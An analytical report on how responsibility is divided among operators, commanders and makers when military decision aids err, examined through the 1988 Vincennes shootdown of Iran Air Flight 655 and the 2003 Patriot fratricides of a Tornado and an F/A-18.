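# Who is held responsible when a military decision aid errs: evidence from mistaken strikes

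## How decision aids work in a decision to fire, and what it means to be responsible

A military decision aid is a system that identifies, ranks, locates or recommends targets but leaves the decision to fire to a person. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, especially in air defence, where a crew may have a minute or less to decide whether an approaching aircraft is attacking. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based radar and combat system, tracks and engages aircraft and missiles. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based counterpart, can classify and engage targets with little human input. Newer aids rely more on intelligence data than on radar. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines data from many sources and proposes targets. The databases that feed an aid count as part of it, because a wrong entry in a target list can mislead as badly as a faulty radar.

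When a decision aid is wrong, or someone misreads it, people can die, and someone has to be held responsible. Three parties may share that responsibility: the operator, who reads the aid's output and acts on it or passes it to whoever authorises fire; the commanders, who set the rules and the training; and the maker, the company or government programme office that designs, builds and updates the aid. The first step in dividing responsibility among them is to find where the error entered.

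### One contact, from echo to launch

When an aircraft is within range of a missile battery, the battery's radar picks up echoes of the pulses it sends out, which give the aircraft's direction and distance and little else. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) explained to the US Congress that a typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which radio waves travel 300 metres. The pulse is therefore far longer than the aircraft, and the target shows up as a blob. The machine does nearly everything at this stage, but people have chosen where the radar stands and which part of the sky it searches.

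Software then joins successive echoes into a track, with a number, course, speed and altitude. A track is already an inference, because the computer has to assume that the echoes come from the same object. Two aircraft flying close together can merge on the radar, and an aircraft that passes behind a mountain can reappear with no history, so nobody can tell which airfield it left. Aegis can also delete tracks that fit preset criteria for clutter, such as weather. The operator can question whether a track is still the aircraft that took off ten minutes ago.

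Identification attaches a label to the track, usually friend, hostile, neutral or unknown. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine manual *AFDP 3-01, Counterair* distinguishes whose side the aircraft is on, what type it is and what it intends. Machines help most with the first two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American doctrine for air and missile defence, divides identification into positive and procedural. Positive identification rests on physical signs, such as a coded radio reply or a visual sighting. Procedural identification rests on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed corridors, heights and times is taken to be friendly, and one that strays may be taken to be hostile. An operator can weigh this evidence and assign the label, or Aegis and Patriot can assign it automatically. In the 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, which was replaced in April 2023, the Joint Chiefs warned that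 automatic identification saves work and time but can lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians.

When a decision aid labels a track automatically, it applies criteria that people wrote and approved, perhaps months earlier and with a different enemy in mind. The joint force commander approves these criteria and the meaning of each label, so an operator who trusts the label "hostile" is also trusting that commander and the manufacturer's programmers.

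The aid then ranks the tracks by threat, works out where a missile could meet each one, and recommends the most urgent for attack. The operator can accept the ranking, question it, or ask another unit what it sees. Authorisation is a separate step, and American doctrine distinguishes permission to prepare an attack, by sending up a fighter or telling a battery to follow the target, from permission to carry it out. The authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector air defence commander or someone higher, but for ballistic missiles, which leave less time, it can pass down to the firing unit. Every unit keeps the right of self-defence. Under the Joint Chiefs' scheme, a commander decides how much uncertainty to accept before firing.

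Release is the launch of the missile. The machine computes the shot and guides the missile, and a person gives the final command to fire. In some modes, the machine launches unless the person stops it.

Decisions about ground targets follow a similar order, though often more slowly. The contact may be a building in a satellite image or an entry in a database, and identification becomes target verification, which means checking before an attack that the target is a lawful military one.

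### What a friend-or-foe reply can prove

Much of the trouble in air defence comes from a single piece of evidence, the aircraft's reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. IFF equipment sends a radio request for a code at 1.03 gigahertz, and the aircraft's transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz. Civilian and military equipment share these frequencies. Military aircraft can also answer an encrypted query, which airliners cannot do. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

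A missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query proves much less than a valid reply does. The aircraft may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder, or the fault may lie with the unit sending the query. Both the aircraft and the querying unit had faults in March 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had never loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

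Silence is also stronger evidence of hostility when a larger share of the aircraft in the area are hostile. Suppose that 98 of 100 aircraft are friendly, two are hostile, and one friendly transponder in twenty fails. About five friendly aircraft will then be silent, along with both hostile ones, so a silent aircraft is more likely to be friendly by five to two. With fifty aircraft on each side and the same failure rate, two or three friendly aircraft and all fifty hostile ones will be silent, so silence is good evidence of hostility. The Office of Technology Assessment argued similarly in 1993 that where the United States controls the air, any unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, and a failure to answer will probably not justify firing.

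A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), conceded that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending aircraft to the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it taught sailors that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who fires on that assumption may be wrong about the aircraft while doing what the Navy asked.

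Other methods can help identify an enemy without its cooperation. Radar can recognise a jet engine from the flicker of its fan blades, but it cannot always identify the aircraft, because the Boeing 757 airliner and the military C-17 transport use the same engine. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the American services agreed that only a combination of many sources could identify an enemy definitively.

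### Consent and veto

A weapon system in consent mode can identify threatening targets but fires only if the crew acts, while one in veto mode engages any target that meets preset conditions unless the crew halts the attack. Aegis and Patriot offer both modes. If a distracted or doubtful operator does nothing, a system in veto mode fires, while one in consent mode lets the target go, and people under attack may die as a result.

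American policy treats a weapon in veto mode as autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons to include systems that an operator can override but that need no further input to select and engage targets. The 2012 version allowed such weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attack, but never to select human beings as targets. The policy is under revision again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published while the update was pending, says that people routinely confuse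 "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised" ones, which is roughly the distinction between consent and veto.

In practice the line can fade. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, set out five levels of human control:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. A person chooses from a list that a program suggests.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
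4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects and attacks with nobody involved.

They argue that approval, the third level, can shrink to a timed veto when the system runs at machine speed. The crew must still press the button before anything fires, but a crew that has only seconds and has been trained to expect the machine to be right is in effect deciding only whether to object.

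Headquarters can supervise a firing unit in the same two ways, by consent or by veto. Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralised control, the unit must ask permission to fire at each track. Under decentralised control, senior officers watch and step in only by exception. So a Patriot crew may be approving what its machine proposes while its headquarters can only veto the crew's decisions. A unit that has lost all contact with headquarters operates "autonomously" in another sense of the word, and its commander assumes full responsibility for what it fires at.

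### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a friendly jet that the aid has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, the operator misses something visible because they were relying on the aid to raise an alarm and it didn't. Distrusting an aid can also be deadly. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988, and Kahn and colleagues count this as a case in which the crew failed to take in correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system.

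Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to three sources: the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system and its displays, and the organisation's training and procedures. These correspond fairly closely to the operator, the maker and the commanders, so a diagnosis of automation bias does not settle who was at fault. The diagnosis is also easy to make in hindsight. A crew that followed bad advice was not necessarily biased. To show bias, one has to show that the crew had contrary evidence, or the means and time to look for some.

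### Six ways to be responsible

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things, and answering one of those questions may not answer the others. The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare* recounts that three crew members of an American radar plane, none of whom had fired anything, faced punishment after US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

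| Kind | What it turns on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether an act, omission or fault contributed to the deaths | The Tornado's silent IFF contributed to its loss |
| Disciplinary | Whether a service member fell short of orders or professional standards | The radar-plane crew members of 1994 |
| Criminal | Whether someone committed an offence, with the state of mind it requires | A court martial convicts an officer who fired while aware that the track was probably an airliner |
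| Civil | Whether a person, company or government owes damages | Relatives of Flight 655's passengers sued the United States and companies that had worked on Aegis |
| State | Whether a country broke its obligations under international law | Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655 |
| Moral | Whether someone deserves blame, whatever the law provides | A commander breaks no rule but knowingly leaves a confusing display in use |

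Causal responsibility is the broadest kind of responsibility and carries the least blame, since even a power supply can be a cause. Criminal responsibility is usually the hardest to establish. A false belief about the situation, which lawyers call a mistake of fact, can remove or reduce guilt, and a decision aid can easily lead people to false beliefs that look reasonable. A prosecutor may then need to prove recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a serious risk. Disciplinary bodies can act on less, and a state can owe reparation even where no individual has committed a crime.

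### Who investigates

Which of these responsibilities come to light depends largely on who investigates the mistaken strike. In a command investigation, a commander appoints one or more officers to establish what happened, whether people followed their orders, and whether anyone should face discipline. These officers can get classified recordings and question the crew quickly, but they cannot convict anyone. The commander who appoints them, or that commander's superiors, may also have written the rules that need examining.

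A board of inquiry is usually a more formal panel with a wider brief. The Royal Air Force board on the Tornado listed contributory factors that ranged from Patriot's classification criteria and crew training to the jet's own IFF and the planning of air routes, and it made 12 recommendations. US Central Command's investigation of the same incident dealt with conduct. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it determined that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures and rules of engagement, and it reported no negligence. Both sets of findings can be true, because a crew can follow bad rules correctly. A board, too, belongs to the service whose work it judges, and the public may see only a summary, which for the Tornado was six pages long.

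Outside bodies include courts, legislatures, United Nations inquiries, civil air-accident investigators and the press. Their independence from the chain of command is a great strength, but they often have to work without the classified data or the crew's testimony. Their powers differ widely, from courts that can order compensation to newspapers that can only publish what they find.

A safety inquiry aims to prevent the next accident. In American military practice, its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may not punish anyone on the basis of statements made under that promise, so witnesses are more willing to speak frankly. Suppose an operator never looked at the altitude readout because nobody on that crew ever did. Telling a disciplinary investigator this would be close to a confession, and a sensible lawyer would advise silence. A safety board would especially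 want to hear it, because it points to a display or training course that will mislead other crews too. Disciplinary investigators focus more on what one person knew and when, because punishment depends on it, and they have less reason to ask why the readout was so easy to ignore. But the services generally keep the safety board's confidential testimony from the public, so relatives of the dead may never read the frankest account of how the crew used the decision aid.

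## The 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. That day, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered a command investigation and assigned it to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, his director of policy and plans. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines Fogarty's findings with reviews by Crist and by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three thought that Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the *Vincennes*, had acted reasonably, but they disagreed about which mistakes had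 mattered and whether anyone should be held responsible for them.

Fogarty could check the crew's memories against data that Aegis had stored on magnetic tape. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia used the tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path second by second and to identify many of the buttons operators had pressed. They could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles, so the findings about those three men depend on testimony.

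### Seven minutes

At 06:43 GMT, the cruiser *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter half an hour earlier. Flight 655 took off during the battle, at 06:47, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, heading towards the ship, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor looked for it in the airline schedule but didn't find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this failure partly to the dark control room, a time-zone change and the late departure.

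At about 06:50, the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code on his panel and announced a possible F-14. A minute later, Rogers's air-defence adviser told the regional naval commander that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time, someone in the control room jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

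When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because the ship had not detected the radar emissions he expected from a fighter. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting that it was descending. He kept repeating this and was yelling by the end. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers gave the order to fire. The missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship.

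Fogarty's team compared the tapes with what the crew had said at the time and remembered afterwards:

| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III code 6760 throughout; civil and military aircraft both use this mode | Mode II code 1100, a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 12,950 feet at launch | Falling in the last 15 miles; 7,800 feet in the ship's report |
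| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from the centre | Off the usual route and apparently turning to attack |

The public heard the crew's version first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The crew seem to have believed what they reported. One operator testified that he could not get 7,800 feet out of his mind. Fogarty traced another sailor's memory of the same figure to a reading that Aegis took 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the wreck fell towards the sea.

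### The false F-14 code

The mistaken identification began on a separate IFF panel, which operators used to query aircraft directly. The panel accepted replies only from an area the operator set with a "range gate". The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed near the airport until someone moved it by hand. If a military aircraft on the ground there answered the query, its code would appear on his panel as though the airliner had sent it. A parked aircraft would normally be too low for its signals to reach the ship at that distance, but the weather that day carried radio signals along the surface well beyond their usual range, an effect called ducting.

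Fogarty accepted this explanation, and the evidence for it is good. The recorded button presses and the weather both fit it, and Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. Nobody established which aircraft had replied. Fogarty thought it could have been an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport, so the sender may not have been the type that the crew announced. He also considered an Iranian aircraft that was sending a similar-looking code, Mode I 11. But it took off as the *Vincennes* was firing, about four minutes after the F-14 report, so it could have confused the crew's memories but could not have caused the original identification.

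The crew could have used the ship's main consoles to catch the mistake, because the consoles matched each IFF reply to a track. The system had recorded only Mode III for this aircraft, and the tactical information coordinator got only Mode III when he queried it again. That was a reason to doubt the F-14 report, but it was weak evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. Any aircraft can send Mode III, and American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use it and fly along airline routes.

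### The false descent

Crowe called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake, and the investigators never fully explained it. A popular theory is that it resulted from a change of track number. Ships that share radar data over a link also share track numbers, and the *Vincennes* reported the airliner as track 4474 before its number changed to 4131. By 06:52, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away. Anyone who asked about 4474 then would have got the wrong aircraft's height and speed.

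Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't fully rule out the theory, since the confusion would have involved the airliner's old number. One operator called up the distant aircraft for five seconds, and its speed of 448 knots was close to the 445 that the ship later reported for the airliner. But the distant aircraft was flying at 11,900 feet, far from the reported 7,800, and the operator who looked at it was not the coordinator who reported the descent. The old number might therefore explain the wrong speed, but it explains the wrong altitude poorly.

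Fogarty offered a simpler possible explanation, that someone mistook range for altitude. The coordinator was reading out the aircraft's range, which fell as it approached. Others may have heard these ranges as altitudes, or he may have confused the two figures on his own console.

The displays made such a slip hard to notice. Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed ships and aircraft as symbols on a map but could not show current altitude. For that, they had to look down at a small readout on their own consoles, which listed altitude as a number among about ten other items and did not show whether it was rising or falling. Between 16 and 12 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed from 11,230 to 12,370 feet in a little under 40 seconds, or roughly 150 feet every five seconds. To tell from the readout that it was climbing, an officer had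 to look twice and remember the first number.

The map screens also showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide, so an airliner well inside it could appear to have strayed. Rogers counted the aircraft's distance from the centreline as a sign of hostility because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

### The gun battle and the expected attack

Fogarty accepted that the surface battle had distracted Rogers from the possible air threat. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed with a round in the barrel, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turn threw books and loose equipment across the control room. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that the crew had to keep switching channels. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that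 time on the boats.

The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark*. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Experience could have reinforced these fears, because most of the aircraft that American ships challenged by radio were military. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but by Fogarty's count, only two of the 150 challenges that American ships in the region issued in the month before the shootdown went to airliners, while 125 went to Iranian military aircraft.

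Two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, proposed that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty thought it might have played a major role, and Crist considered it the most reasonable explanation for the altitude reports. The diagnosis is plausible, but nobody could test it. The specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and a sailor who simply confused range with altitude might have given the same reports.

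Rogers had weakened a check on such errors by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, as his adviser, for operations in the Gulf. That left a less experienced officer, who had not finished the formal qualification, to coordinate the air-defence team. The coordinator of tactical information thought this officer weak and began to take the lead himself. The adviser had to report both the air and the surface battle to headquarters by radio, so he had less time to examine the aircraft's track. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on the team's reports, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

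### The unanswered warnings

Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated the radio warnings. UPI (1988) reported from ICAO's summary that American ships sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner had no equipment to receive. They sent four more on the civilian distress frequency, three from the *Vincennes* and one from the frigate USS *Sides*. The airline had told its pilots to monitor that frequency at all times over the Gulf. ICAO concluded that the crew either were not listening or did not realise the warnings were for them.

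Crowe called the crew's failure to monitor the frequency and reply "significantly negligent" and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility for the deaths. Fogarty's findings only partly support him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to listen, and he found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The Navy already had evidence of the danger from 8 June, when a British Airways flight obeyed an American warship's order to turn while landing at Dubai and nearly collided with another airliner. In its written case to the International Court of Justice, Iran quoted ICAO's finding that American warships had not coordinated with civilian air traffic controllers at all.

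ICAO's governing council was more restrained than either government. According to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), Iran asked the council to condemn the United States and recognise the shootdown as an international crime. In March 1989, the council instead deplored the accidental destruction of the aircraft, which it said resulted from "events and errors in identification".

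### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up the leaked findings in its title. The evidence supports the conclusion that Aegis didn't malfunction, since the radar was accurate and the computers stored the right altitude and code, but it doesn't show that the design was good. The range gate also worked as designed when it stayed behind at Bandar Abbas, which is probably how another aircraft's code ended up on the supervisor's panel.

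The official reviewers recognised this, at least in their recommendations. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track, and to consider putting altitude on the large screens. Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, tried a mock-up of the Aegis control room and thought afterwards that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe suggested labelling aircraft "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

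Iran took the opposite view of the displays. In its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, which the two governments later settled, it argued that the consoles gave speed and altitude in simple figures, updated every few seconds, and that nobody could conceivably have misread them. This argument helped Iran's case because it made an honest mistake less believable. But people do misread simple figures, especially when they look at a list only once while under fire.

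Still, the interface was not solely to blame, because the crew had used the same readouts to report the aircraft's altitude correctly until it was about 15 miles away. The case against the design is strongest for the IFF panel, where the equipment made a specific error easy and the operator committed it. For the altitude mistake, the evidence shows at most that a better display would probably have exposed it sooner.

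Another criticism concerns the rules of engagement, which set out when a ship may fire. After the attack on the *Stark*, the Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe argued that neither the false code nor the false descent was critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant to defend the crew, but if he was right, a crew that read every display correctly could still have shot down the airliner. Much of the responsibility would then belong to the people who wrote the rules and sent a cruiser to apply them under a busy air route. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules, and the U.S. Department of Defense deleted most of their text from the public report, so outsiders cannot check how much choice the rules left to a captain.

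The evidence suggests that Rogers had some choice. He had held his fire at 20 miles because he wanted more evidence, and Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of the *Sides*, Commander David Carlson, was watching the same aircraft and judged it no threat, noting its altitude of 11,000 feet, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Carlson had an easier decision, since the aircraft was going to pass his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. But his judgement makes it hard to accept Crowe's claim that Rogers had no other prudent course.

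Carlson later blamed the captain and crew more directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported on his 1989 article in a naval magazine, in which he wrote that the *Vincennes* had been consistently aggressive in the month before the shootdown and that other officers had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". Carlson knew the ship's conduct at first hand, but he was only guessing when he wrote that its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do, and Rogers's restraint at 20 miles counts against that motive. His criticism applies better to the gun battle. Fogarty found that the boats had fired first and were closing on the American ships, and he judged that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. That finding doesn't settle whether a more cautious captain would have gone so close to the boats.

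### The censure that Carlucci withdrew

Fogarty recommended that nobody face disciplinary or administrative action. Crist disagreed only about the air-defence adviser, whom the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. In the last minute and forty seconds, Lustig had told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, without checking his readout, which would have shown it climbing. Crist issued him a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that the information was accurate.

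Crowe opposed the letter. He did not think Lustig was culpable, because a team in combat has to rely on its members' reports. He also pointed out that a non-punitive letter is supposed to teach an officer privately without affecting their career, which the publicity had made impossible. Carlucci agreed and, on 19 August 1988, ordered Crist to withdraw the letter, which had been in effect for two weeks and was the only formal sanction to come out of the investigation.

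Crowe's first reason fits poorly with his own recommendations. He wrote that the adviser or the air-defence coordinator should clearly confirm important reports such as a descending altitude, particularly when a captain is about to fire. That is very close to the duty that Crist thought Lustig had neglected. Crowe could recommend a practice for future crews without faulting Lustig for omitting it, but he did not explain why that distinction applied here.

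Rogers stayed in command of the *Vincennes* until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit. The award covered his whole period in command, although people sometimes describe it as a medal for shooting down the airliner. It shows that the Navy did not regard the shootdown as a bar to honouring him.

### Whether automation bias fits

The altitude error was nearly the reverse of automation bias, although the shootdown often appears in discussions of that bias. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the men believed each other instead. Lustig told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. Aegis had not recommended the F-14 identification either, and Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to distinguish types of aircraft.

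The term fits the IFF error better. The supervisor accepted a code from a machine and announced it to the ship, although the main system held a different code and he had about four minutes to compare them. But he was choosing between two machine readings, and he chose the one that matched the attack everyone expected. That expectation explains his choice at least as well as excessive trust in automation does.

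The distinction matters for training. If the Navy had taught this crew to be more sceptical of machines in general, the supervisor might have questioned the code on his panel, but Lustig would have had even less reason to look at the altitude on his readout.

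## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews followed a computer that had labelled the jets as enemy missiles, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* made their mistake even though their main computer held the right data.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the campaign. The system did well at its assigned job of stopping ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a battery's radar signal.

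### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path and lack of an IFF response matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. The battery's crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried its IFF, got no reply and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

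Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review by the US Army psychologist Hawley of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the label to the aircraft's destruction, which may measure a longer interval. The British figure is probably the most reliable, because the board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

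A minute was long enough for a radio call, but the battery was poorly equipped to make a useful one. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. According to The Cove, the other Tornado had a working IFF. A Patriot crew that knew the two aircraft were flying home together would have had good reason to doubt the label.

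The crew could also have waited, and the board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that Patriot's classification was wrong, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British were partly responsible for the Tornado's failure to respond to IFF queries. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault, and British procedures did not require anyone to confirm after take-off that the IFF was responding. The board called the airmen's instructions for flying home without IFF misleading, and the airmen could follow them only if they knew that the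 equipment had failed.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. He damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover.

### The Navy jet

After the Tornado was lost, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic (veto) mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

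Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 behind another F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gave US Central Command's account of what followed. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same "missile" and concluded that the battery itself was the target, and each unit's report made the others more confident.

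*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies mostly on unnamed Army sources, reported that the second crew's screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. White saw the launch and tried to evade the two interceptors, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

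It is therefore possible that nobody decided to fire. Commanders had used standby so that a person would have to consent to each shot, and the tactical director gave that consent without realising it. The Washington Post described an order to launch, but the wording of Central Command's summary is closer to Hawley's version. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story from 2004, quotes the summary's statements that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that proper procedures for obtaining that status "were violated".

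The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Hawley writes that the track was false, created by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two accounts. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track.

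Riggs's sources said that pressing one more tab would have shown the crew whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could look. The check would have worked if the track was following the jet, but if interference had created the track, its speed might have been false too. Investigators could not easily reconstruct the event because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

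About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the lead F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and did not fire. Like the captain of the *Sides* in 1988, they had an easier decision because they were farther from the apparent danger and had more time. Even so, their restraint suggests that officers could recognize at least some false missiles from the data.

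The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each mislabel one track in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same track only once in a million. But if interference between the radars causes the error, both are likely to make it, and the second report adds very little evidence.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign. It called this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, although the exact figure is about 4,556 to 1. When real missiles are so rare, even a very accurate system can mislabel more aircraft as missiles than there are real missiles. The table assumes that Patriot labels all nine real missiles correctly and mislabels a small share of friendly flights as missiles. The error rates are illustrative.

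| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | Expected false missiles | Chance that a "missile" is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |

Even an error rate of one in 1,000 flights would have made more than four in five missile labels in this campaign false. Patriot also had more than one chance to mislabel each flight. The Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units in the region, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If each flight produced 50 sightings, there would be about two million, and Patriot would still mislabel two aircraft at an error rate of one in a million sightings.

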